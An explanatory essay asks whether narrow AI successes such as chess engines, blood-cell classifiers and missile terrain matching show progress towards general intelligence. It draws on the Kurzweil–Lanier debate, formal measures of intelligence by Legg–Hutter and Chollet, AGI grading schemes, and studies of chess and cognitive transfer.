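# Do narrow AI successes in chess, blood-cell diagnosis and cruise-missile terrain tracking count as evidence of general machine intelligence?

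## The argument from chess, blood cells and cruise missiles

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is a computer system that performs only one task or a small fixed set of tasks, such as playing chess, classifying blood cells from microscope images or steering a cruise missile. Such systems often do their one job better than people do. General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and people have a good deal of it. Around 2000, some writers on technology, including Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had built early reading machines and speech-recognition systems, pointed to the growing number of narrow systems as a sign that machine intelligence was rising towards the human level. Critics disputed the inference then, and people still dispute it.

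### The exchange with Lanier

One of the critics was Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, who wrote the essay "One Half of a Manifesto" in 2000 against a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". He added a postscript about Kurzweil after the two spoke in succession at an event in Atlanta. Kurzweil (2001) answered both pieces in *One Half of an Argument*. He quotes Lanier as writing that "the whole enterprise of Artificial Intelligence is based on an intellectual mistake", and his direct answer takes only two short paragraphs.

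Kurzweil wrote that until computers match people in every dimension, sceptics can always point to some unmet goal. Once a machine reaches a goal, he argued, people stop counting the achievement as AI and treat it as a useful technique, a habit now called the AI effect. He also argued that machines can do a rapidly growing range of tasks that once needed intelligent human attention. He cited "hundreds of examples of narrow AI", including computers that evaluate electrocardiograms and blood-cell images, make medical diagnoses, guide cruise missiles, make investment decisions and route emails and phone calls, and wrote that "the domains are becoming broader".

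Chess is not on that list but comes from Kurzweil's other writings. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil named chess, the diagnosis of certain medical conditions, stock trading and cruise-missile guidance as narrow domains in which computers already exceeded human intelligence. He later added blood tests and electrocardiograms, which he thought machines could read about as accurately as physicians. Chess had interested him for longer than the other examples. In an earlier book, in a passage that now circulates under the heading Kurzweil Technologies, he wrote that when a machine became world champion we would have to think more of computers, less of ourselves or less of chess. He guessed that we would think less of chess, which was a prediction of the AI effect for that game.

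The complaint about the AI effect explains why people might undervalue a machine's success, but it doesn't show that they do. Someone who thinks less of chess after a program wins at it may be unfairly raising the standard for intelligence, or may have learned that a player can reach the top without much of what we had assumed the game required. Which of these has happened depends on how the program works.

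In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) distinguished quantity from quality, arguing that computers get bigger and faster but computer science doesn't necessarily improve at the same pace. He also asked whether Kurzweil was picking the data points that fit his exponential curves. A pessimist, he noted, could start with Sputnik, go on through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the day, and "prove" that space exploration was winding down. He also pointed out that dinosaurs grew larger and larger, probably in an arms race, but never became as large as the universe. Lanier did not deny that exponential trends exist, but he thought they tend to be local and run into limits or other processes.

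Kurzweil had fair answers to some of this. He replied that the dinosaurs are a poor analogy because greater size may or may not help an animal, whereas cheaper computation is always an advantage. He reported that his curves became clearer as he added more devices. When one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, pressure builds to find the next, and in his view a chain of such replacements keeps the overall trend exponential. He conceded more on software, estimating that the productivity of programmers doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. By that estimate, software productivity still grew exponentially but far more slowly than hardware improved, which was Lanier's point.

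The list of narrow systems matters to the exchange because a chart of processor speeds can't answer someone who says that speed isn't the issue. A program that reads electrocardiograms is at least the right kind of answer, since it does something software could not do before. Kurzweil's figures on speech recognition also describe new abilities. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought a package with a 1,000-word vocabulary that could not handle continuous speech, and by 2001 $50 bought one with a 100,000-word vocabulary that could.

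But the phrase about broadening domains has two readings, and Kurzweil did not choose between them. It can mean that machines as a group handle more and more tasks, or that individual systems do. The list supports the first reading well. An electrocardiogram reader and a missile computer are separate systems, and building one does not broaden what the other can do. Only the second reading describes movement towards general intelligence in any one machine, so the claim that narrow AI will broaden step by step until it is general depends on it. The nearest thing to evidence for that reading in the reply is the speech software, which by 2001 had some ability to understand natural-language commands as well as take dictation.

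### Kurzweil's definition of narrow AI

In the questions and answers accompanying his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defined narrow AI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". His examples had grown to include programs that fly and land aircraft, guide autonomous weapons and run industrial processes. He said all of them had been research projects a couple of decades earlier.

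Kurzweil's definition of narrow AI differs from the more common one given at the start. His requires a system to perform at least as well as a person but does not limit what else the system can do. The common definition sets no level of performance and restricts the system to one task or a few. A mediocre chess program is therefore narrow AI in the common sense but not in Kurzweil's. A machine that equalled people at chess and at everything else would fit the letter of his definition, although he obviously did not intend that, since he contrasted narrow AI with "strong" AI, his term for artificial intelligence at the human level. The common definition is better because it includes the restriction that makes it hard to infer general intelligence from narrow success.

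The definition of general intelligence used above follows a common one, which Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?* states as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. Researchers have developed formal measures of this idea, but the argument needs only the informal version. Under this definition, generality is a matter of degree and depends on variety, so doing one thing superbly does not make a system more general.

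### Two ways of copying a brain

Kurzweil had what he called a specific game plan for reaching general intelligence, and its main resource was the human brain. He did not expect general intelligence to come just from adding more narrow programs. The brain-emulation thesis is the claim that machines will reach human-level general intelligence by reproducing the brain's working principles, or its detailed structure, in a computer. Reproducing the principles is a quite different project from reproducing the structure.

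In the first, scientists study how the brain works and build the same methods into machines. Kurzweil's reply to Lanier described the brain as hundreds of regions, each with its own types of neurons and pattern of connections. Researchers model the regions one at a time and write software that transforms information in the same way. The software need not imitate each neuron, as long as its results are equivalent to those of the whole cluster it replaces. Kurzweil's main example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had combined models of more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. Watts's software matched the results of subtle experiments on human hearing. As the front end of a speech recogniser, it could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems could not do.

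Kurzweil also argued that the design to be learned is fairly small. He estimated that the human genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, while describing the connections in a brain would take about a million times more information than the genome contains. So the genome can't specify the connections one by one. It must specify processes that start with much randomness and organise themselves as the person interacts with the world. This is a reasonable argument that engineers would not have to specify a brain connection by connection. It is a weaker guide to how hard the job is, because a short set of instructions is of little use to someone who doesn't yet know how cells carry them out.

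The second project copies a particular person's brain. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil distinguished scanning the brain to understand it from scanning it to download it. One method is to freeze a brain just before death, cut it into very thin slices and record every neuron, every connection and the concentration of chemical messengers at every synapse, the gap across which neurons signal to each other. Another is to send microscopic robots through the capillaries of a living brain to make the same record from inside. A computer would then re-create the whole arrangement, including memories. In Psychology Today's *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think* (2000), Kurzweil imagined such a copy of himself. It would remember growing up in Queens and going to college at MIT, and it would insist that it was the original Ray,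 even though the biological Ray would still be alive and could disagree.

Either project could fail without the other. The first would struggle if the brain's methods turned out to be too tangled for anyone to state as principles, but a sufficiently exact copy might still work. If scanning never becomes fine enough to make such a copy, the first project could still go ahead with partial knowledge. The two also overlap, since Kurzweil accepted that even copying a brain requires understanding how small pieces of its tissue process signals. Asked in the 2005 questions and answers whether we would simply copy a human brain into a supercomputer, Kurzweil preferred to answer in terms of the first project, saying that a full understanding of the brain's methods would enlarge the set of techniques available for building AI.

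### The argument in steps

Kurzweil never set out the argument from narrow AI as a numbered proof. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Playing chess, judging blood cells in an image and guiding a missile are tasks that call for intelligence when people do them.
2. Machines now do these tasks as well as people do, or better.
3. So machines have intelligence of a limited kind, one task at a time.
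4. The range of tasks that machines can do is growing, and the domains are becoming broader.
5. No human ability lies permanently beyond this growth.
6. So machines will come to match the whole range of human intelligence.

Steps 1 and 4 stay close to the wording of the 2001 reply. Step 2 is the claim from the 1999 book, and the 2005 definition includes it. Step 5 also comes from the 1999 book, where Kurzweil predicted that machines would rival and then surpass any human skill, including the ability to place ideas in many different contexts.

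The argument can be challenged at two points. The first is the move from steps 1 and 2 to step 3. People use intelligence to do long division, and a pocket calculator does it better, yet nobody concludes much about the calculator's intelligence. If we define intelligence as success at tasks of this sort, step 3 follows, but it no longer gives any indication of what the machine could do next. The second is step 5. We can't tell just from a list of tasks that machines have mastered whether the remaining tasks are harder in kind. Kurzweil named some of those remaining tasks in 1999, when he said that computers could not describe the objects on a crowded kitchen table, summarise a film or tie a pair of shoelaces.

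He supported step 5 mostly with the growth of computing power and the example of the brain. He argued that the brain presumably obeys the laws of physics, so it is a very complex machine, and it already has all the abilities in question. This is a serious argument, but its strength doesn't depend on anyone having written a chess program.

### Four conclusions

Much of the disagreement over narrow AI comes from people drawing different conclusions from the same examples. At least four are worth keeping apart:

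- (A) The system itself is generally intelligent.
- (B) The system's methods lead towards general intelligence.
- (C) General machine intelligence is possible.
- (D) Machines will reach general intelligence by copying the brain.

C is the least demanding of the four. Anyone who accepts A or D must also accept C, but one can accept C and reject the other three. An objection to A, such as that a chess program can only play chess, does not count against C.

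Refuting A does not refute Kurzweil, who denied it in the same passage of the 1999 book that lists the successes. There he called human intelligence overall "far more supple and flexible". In 2001 he agreed that no machine had passed the Turing test in its original form, which requires a computer to pass for a person in unrestricted conversation.

Kurzweil held B for only some narrow systems. He expected progress in chess to be repeated in other fields, where people would have the same experience as Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Kasparov was confident in 1990 that no computer would come close to beating him, but programs kept gaining about 45 rating points a year, and one beat him in 1997. This is a claim about rates of improvement, and it would hold even if each field needed entirely new methods. As for methods, Kurzweil called pattern recognition the heart of human intelligence and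 favoured techniques that organise themselves, such as neural networks, which learn from examples and borrow loosely from the structure of the brain. He rejected programming intelligence rule by rule, and he did not think that one enormous run of simulated evolution would produce it either. A blood-cell classifier that learns from examples therefore fits his description much better than a guidance routine that engineers wrote out in full.

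He asserted C without reservation in every one of these works, and he used the list of narrow systems against Lanier to defend it. If the whole enterprise rested on a mistake, we would not expect it to keep producing machines that do what only people could do before. This argument has some force against a sweeping charge, but less against a critic who grants that the tools are useful and denies that they have much to do with general intelligence.

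Kurzweil also asserted D, more firmly in some years than in others. In 1999 he presented reverse engineering the brain as one of many credible approaches. In 2001 he presented it as the game plan, though not as the only route. The Scientific American article makes the strongest claim. After mentioning hand-written rules, neural networks and simulated evolution, it predicts that we will eventually learn to program intelligence by copying the human brain. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil supported D with Watts's model of hearing, other models of neurons and the improvement in brain scanning. He mentioned the blood-cell readers and cruise missiles only later in that reply, when answering the charge of an intellectual mistake, and did not present either as copied from the brain.

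## What "narrow" and "general" mean, and how generality can be measured

Judging how general a system is requires deciding how to count the environments it can handle. Chess could count as one environment or as a vast number of different positions. Every image a cell classifier processes is new, and a missile may fly over terrain that no missile has crossed before. The informal definition doesn't settle whether such variety makes a system less narrow, so it can't settle whether Kurzweil's domains were really becoming broader.

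### A weighted sum over environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the informal definition into a formula. In their framework an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and an environment answers each action with a new observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can. The environment fixes what earns reward, so almost any game, puzzle or job fits the scheme. The agent's score is

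Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where the symbols have these meanings:

- Υ (upsilon) is the score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
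- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Simplicity here is different from ease, since an environment can have an elaborate structure and still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

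A toy example with four environments shows how a specialist scores under the sum. Perfect play earns 1 in each environment, and the complexities are kept small to simplify the arithmetic (the rules of chess would really take far more than 12 bits). One agent plays perfect chess and does nothing useful elsewhere. The other is a simple learner that keeps a table of what its recent actions earned and repeats the ones that worked.

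| Environment | K | Weight | Chess expert's V | Simple learner's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A button pays only if it differs from the last one pressed | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Giving up a small reward now brings a larger one next turn | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 12 | 1/4,096 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.0002 | 0.328 |

The learner scores about 1,300 times as much as the expert. Part of the gap arises because the expert is useless at three of the four tasks, but on a plain average the expert would still score 0.25 to the learner's 0.45. The rest comes from the weights given to the tasks. Finding the button that always pays would add 1,024 times as much to the expert's score as perfect chess does.

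Legg and Hutter draw the same conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. They rank it below a very basic learning program because it would miss even trivial regularities in anything other than chess. A cell classifier that no longer learns would do just as badly, since it labels every input as a type of cell. So would a missile computer that finds its position by map matching, which means comparing sensor readings with a stored map and choosing the best fit. All three would score near the bottom of the scale. The score depends on what we count as the agent, though. The procedure that trained the classifier could learn regularities in many other kinds of data, so it would rank well above the finished classifier.

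One serious problem with the measure is that no program can compute K exactly, so nobody can calculate a real system's score. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, which tests can approximate, much as mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern although nobody can check for every pattern. Legg and Veness later tried to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and found that it was not straightforward.

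The weighting is harder to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity outright. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Mastering ten thousand complicated trades would therefore barely raise an agent's score, so the score doesn't match what most people mean by general intelligence.

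The weights also depend on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score if someone picks the machine to suit it. Such a machine gives enormous weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one chosen rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. A chess program could get a near-top score this way. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Because of this proof, the score can't be called objective. The verdict on Deep Blue is less affected, since Legg and Hutter found that natural choices of machine made little difference to how simple agents ranked.

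### Efficiency at learning

For Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a high level of skill is the wrong thing to measure in the first place. François Chollet, then at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out some detail, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

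Value is how much we care about the task. The remaining terms, apart from skill, are defined, like K, using shortest program length. Prior knowledge is the share of the task's solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that would still be missing if we had the untrained system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in practice sessions. If that program also works on the real test, the difficulty is 0.

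Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and each starts with prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2, so its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The second needs experience of 0.9, so its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.6. By this measure, the first is more than three times as intelligent, despite their equal skill. If engineers build the whole solution into a system, it has nothing left to generalise, so its generalisation difficulty and score are both 0, however well it performs.

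Chollet justifies this harsh result by arguing that developers can "buy" skill. They can write their own understanding into the program, in which case the intelligence on display is theirs. He compares the program to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof. They can also supply practically unlimited data. Given a dense enough table of situations and good responses, a program that only looks up the nearest match could master any video game but hardly handle anything new. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

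This gives the sceptics a better answer to Kurzweil's complaint about the AI effect than he allowed for. People who stop calling a chess program intelligent may have noticed that the intelligence was in the process that produced the program.

Chollet also grades systems by how far they can go beyond what they, or their developers, have already met:

- No generalisation: nothing about the task is uncertain. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every possible game is an example.
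- Local generalisation: the system handles new cases of a known kind, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs sorts photographs it has not seen.
- Broad generalisation: the system copes with situations its makers could not foresee, across a wide field such as driving or housework. One proposed test is to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.
- Extreme generalisation: the system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples outside biology.

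A trained cell classifier is close to a textbook case of local generalisation. A chess engine shows local generalisation at most. It meets positions nobody has seen before, but the rules of the game never change, and Chollet puts Deep Blue among the systems that consist entirely of built-in knowledge. The missile also shows local generalisation at most, since it tolerates the kinds of reading errors its designers expected but needs people to supply a map of any new territory. The classifier differs from the other two in that its training procedure turned examples into a skill, whereas engineers gave Deep Blue and the missile computer theirs. Legg and Hutter's score for the finished systems does not reflect that difference.

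Kurzweil himself defined intelligence as the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter object that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is a fair objection to counting hardware or energy, but it has less force against Chollet, who counts information. Legg and Hutter also accept that their own measure rewards agents for learning quickly from data.

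Chollet's formula is no easier to compute than theirs. His practical substitute was a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the test-taker sees about three examples of how a coloured grid changes and must work out the rule. A later version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts a system into an unfamiliar game-like environment and compares the number of moves it needs to solve it with the number people need. These tests are much more usable than the formula but also narrower, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

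### The case against a single scale

Chollet did not believe in an absolute scale either. He noted that people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. He argued that human intelligence is itself specialised, so any measure has to start from a chosen range of tasks.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* and reject the idea that intelligences can be ranked on one line. They find this idea in Kurzweil, who expected narrow AI to "continue to become less narrow" as developers combined methods, and in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes machines that start far below a human baseline, reach it and rise past it. They point out that even a curve of exponential progress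 needs a quantity called intelligence on its vertical axis.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue mainly that ranking systems depends on weights that we have no way to settle. We would have to divide mental work into types of task, decide how much each type matters and combine the results, and they see no fact about intelligence that could tell us which weights are right. One model will give a system a precise score, but there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different score. Suppose system A scores 90 on language and 20 on vision, while system B scores 50 and 60. A wins by 69 to 53 if language counts for 70 per cent, but B wins by 57 to 41 if vision counts for 70 per cent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that "human-level" is a vague and shifting standard that favours whatever our species happens to do well.

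Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who classes chatbots as "savant systems", which far exceed people at some things and fall well short at others. She distinguishes these from "strict AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a machine whose behaviour on ordinary mental tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. Such a machine need not come before superintelligence, so Schneider warns that people who wait for it as a signal may be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, and conclude that generality is a matter of degree along many dimensions, with no sharp break between narrow and general. A chess engine, a cell classifier and a missile computer are good at different things, so on this view it makes little sense to ask which is closest to human intelligence.

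The argument is convincing for close comparisons but weaker for lopsided ones. A weighting that ranked Deep Blue above a person would have to put nearly all the weight on chess, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. If one system is at least as good as another at every task on a list, every weighting of those tasks ranks it at least as high. Kurzweil's prediction that machines will match the whole range of human skills is a claim of this kind, so it needs no weights. But he can't treat a growing number of narrow successes as a measure of progress towards that point.

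### Graded definitions of AGI

A scale still has practical uses. If researchers fix a standard in advance, nobody can quietly raise it after a machine succeeds, as Kurzweil complained people do. One number is also easier to follow over time than fifty. And people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so we can infer something about a person's other abilities from a single score, although the same may not hold for machines.

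Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an influential attempt to measure generality in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their two measures: performance, or how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a set level. Performance has six levels, from no AI to superhuman. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, Deep Blue is listed as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", meaning that it performs at least at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults, while the matching cell for general AI was still empty. The grid improves on a single scale because a chess program can reach the top of the narrow column without becoming more general. A cell classifier or missile computer would also go in the narrow column,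 at a level set by its performance.

However, the grid had only those two columns for generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticised this and proposed five levels, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered. Google DeepMind has since moved towards a list of mental abilities, set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures generality as a percentage. It counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reading and writing, mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage, each weighted at 10 per cent. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent.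 A chess engine, a cell classifier and a missile computer would all score about zero, because the tests cover none of the things they do.

GPT-5's abilities are uneven, which its total score doesn't show. It earned full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, and nothing for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, but adding up ten scores lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage would still get nine points for the speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps the ten abilities but averages them in different ways, and the models' scores change with the method. The geometric mean, an extreme case, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so both GPT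 models would get zero overall because they scored zero on memory storage.

So Model Y exists and is easy to find. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They call their weights one of many possible choices, say that the total could mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile. But the profile also shows that GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so by this list it was the more capable of the two, however the abilities are weighted.

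### Two hard cases

A program might play chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, better than any person. It could be three separate engines behind a menu, or a single learning procedure that learns each game by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did. The two designs are equally general if we count tasks, and both are still narrow AI because three board games are a small, fixed set. Three complicated games also add almost nothing to Legg and Hutter's sum.

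Chollet would distinguish the menu from the learning procedure. In his terms, a finished player is only a product, and any intelligence belongs to the procedure that made it. The menu has no such procedure, so its programmers would have to add a fourth game themselves. The learning procedure might acquire a similar fourth game without new code. That makes it somewhat more general, but less so than its record suggests, because it can generate unlimited experience by playing itself. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaZero outside board games.

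People who excel at one thing are another kind of hard case. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss calendrical savants, who can name the day of the week for any date over decades or even centuries, as a short program can. The label "savant" usually implies a disability, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to it as a stereotype. They think calendrical savants have an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and take this pattern as evidence against a single scale.

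People with a single extraordinary skill may also hold conversations, recognise faces and find their way around a strange town, though perhaps less easily than most, so they are not narrow in the sense that the program is. The same is true of a chess champion. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

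## When success at one task is evidence of wider ability

Kasparov and Deep Blue both played superb chess, but their play alone could not have shown that only Kasparov would cope with new rules. Good play is evidence of other abilities only if players who lack those abilities would rarely play so well. We can calculate how strong this evidence is with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

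The rule is simplest with odds. If something has a probability of 0.2, the odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. To revise the odds, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose we test an unfamiliar system that we think has a 0.2 chance of having wide ability, meaning that it would also do well at many other tasks. If it does have wide ability, it has a 0.95 chance of passing the test. How strongly a pass suggests wide ability then depends on how often a narrow system would pass.

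| | Narrow systems rarely pass | Narrow systems usually pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass with wide ability | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a pass without it | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9.5 | 1.06 |
| Odds before the test | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Odds after a pass | 2.38 | 0.26 |
| Probability of wide ability after a pass | 0.70 | 0.21 |

The system did the same thing in both columns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The competitor here is the hypothesis that the system is narrow, and a pass does little to undermine it if narrow systems usually pass too.

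A task is diagnostic of wide ability if a system with wide abilities is much more likely to master it than a system without them. This doesn't depend on how hard people find the task. Most people can't do long division instantly, for example, but an instant correct answer is, if anything, evidence that it came from a calculator, which can do little besides arithmetic.

The starting probability also matters. Deep Blue's engineers at IBM would not have given it a 0.2 chance of wide ability, because they knew what they had put into it. If we start from 0.001, even a likelihood ratio of 9.5 leaves the probability below 0.01. Success at a task is most useful as evidence when we can't see how a system works, or when we are trying to predict what kind of system will eventually succeed.

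The hardest number to estimate is the chance that a narrow system would pass. It depends on whether the task has a narrow solution, a method that doesn't require abilities that are much use elsewhere. Often people learn that such a method exists only when someone finds it. Until then, they have to rely on their own failure to think of one, which is weak evidence that none exists.

### Why chess looked diagnostic

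In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any chess program able to beat everyone would be a program of general intelligence, as temperamental as a person and liable to turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. He thought a narrow program had almost no chance of beating everyone, so for him a win would have been nearly conclusive evidence of wide ability. Davis, a computer scientist who quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979.

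The idea seemed plausible because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this in 1904. A single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Psychologists disagree about the reason. Spearman proposed a general mental energy, while others think that different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes, or that abilities help each other to develop. On any of these accounts, a person's skill at one task is some evidence of skill at another.

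Success at chess is not much evidence of wider ability. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants. It found a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with short-term memory, processing speed and acquired knowledge were about the same. At 0.24, differences in one quantity account for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. If both follow a bell curve, a player two standard deviations above the average in chess has a 69 per cent chance of being above average in fluid reasoning, compared with 50 per cent for a player picked at random, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2 (the likelihood ratio).

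Chess skill correlated less strongly with fluid reasoning in samples of ranked players (0.14) than in samples of unranked players (0.32), and less strongly among adults (0.11) than among young people (0.32). Burgoyne and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of age from that of skill, because all the adults were ranked and most of the young people were not. The ranked players were also fairly similar to one another in strength, which tends to lower a correlation. Full-scale IQ had no significant correlation with chess skill (0.10), but that estimate rests on only six results. The correlation rises to 0.24 without one elite group, in which players with higher IQs tended to be weaker.

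These figures describe differences between people, all of whom have general intelligence in the sense used here. We expect a chess champion to have ordinary abilities outside chess mainly because the champion is human. Before chess computers, every good chess player was a person, so nobody had seen chess skill without those other abilities.

### Whether learning chess makes people cleverer

Chess might also be connected with wider ability because learning it produces that ability. Psychologists call it transfer when learning one task improves performance on another, and far transfer when the tasks have little in common, as with chess and reading. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, or 7 to 8 points on an IQ scale. This gap would appear if chess made people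 cleverer, but also if cleverer people were more likely to take up the game and stay with it.

Experiments in schools can separate these explanations. *Beyond the 64 Squares*, an earlier meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet, pooled 24 studies with 5,221 participants. Children who had chess lessons did better than those who hadn't, by 0.38 standard deviations in mathematics, 0.25 in literacy and 0.34 overall. But most of the studies compared them with children who carried on with their usual lessons, so the gain might have come from the novelty of the chess lessons, an enthusiastic instructor or the teachers' expectations. To rule this out, researchers need an active control group, in which children do some other new and interesting activity. Only one study had such a group, and it found an effect of just 0.10.

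Sala and Gobet ran two more experiments with active controls, described in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017). In the first, with 233 children from Italian schools, some classes had 25 hours of chess lessons, others 25 hours of draughts, and the rest only their normal lessons. On a test of six mathematical problems, the chess group averaged 1.64 after adjustment for age and earlier scores, the draughts group 1.75 and the remaining children 1.83. These differences could easily be due to chance.

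In the second experiment, chess or the board game Go replaced 15 hours of mathematics and science. The chess class averaged 2.30 on the same test, the Go class 1.63 and the class with normal lessons 2.60. The difference between chess and normal lessons was not significant. The experiment included only 52 children, with one class in each group, so other differences between the classes could easily explain the results.

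A much larger trial in England, by Jerrim and colleagues, compared 1,965 pupils who had a year of chess lessons with 1,900 who did not. A year after the lessons ended, public examinations showed no difference between the groups in mathematics, science or literacy. The trial had no active control group, but this would normally exaggerate the benefits of chess. The trial might have missed a benefit that faded within the year.

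Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, estimated the far-transfer effect of chess at 0.13 from all the usable studies, and at 0.01 after correcting for publication bias and keeping only studies with active controls. The lower estimate is based on just three samples, so the evidence on chess is limited by itself. However, music lessons, video games and working-memory training also had effects close to zero, and most of these had more evidence.

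So a person's chess skill probably reflects abilities they already had, which help with the game and make people more likely to take it up. Practising chess mostly makes people better at chess. If that is true even of people, who have other abilities that practice could improve, we have little reason to expect a program to gain other abilities by getting better at chess.

### Why machines need not follow the human pattern

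Abilities tend to go together in a population when they have common causes. Human brains share a basic design, and schooling or illness can affect many abilities at once. But engineers who build a chess program can leave out everything that would help with other tasks. If a chess engine, a cell classifier and a missile computer each score 100 on their own task and 0 on the other two, the correlation between any two tasks across the three systems is −0.5. Learning that one of these systems plays good chess should then make us less confident that it can classify cells.

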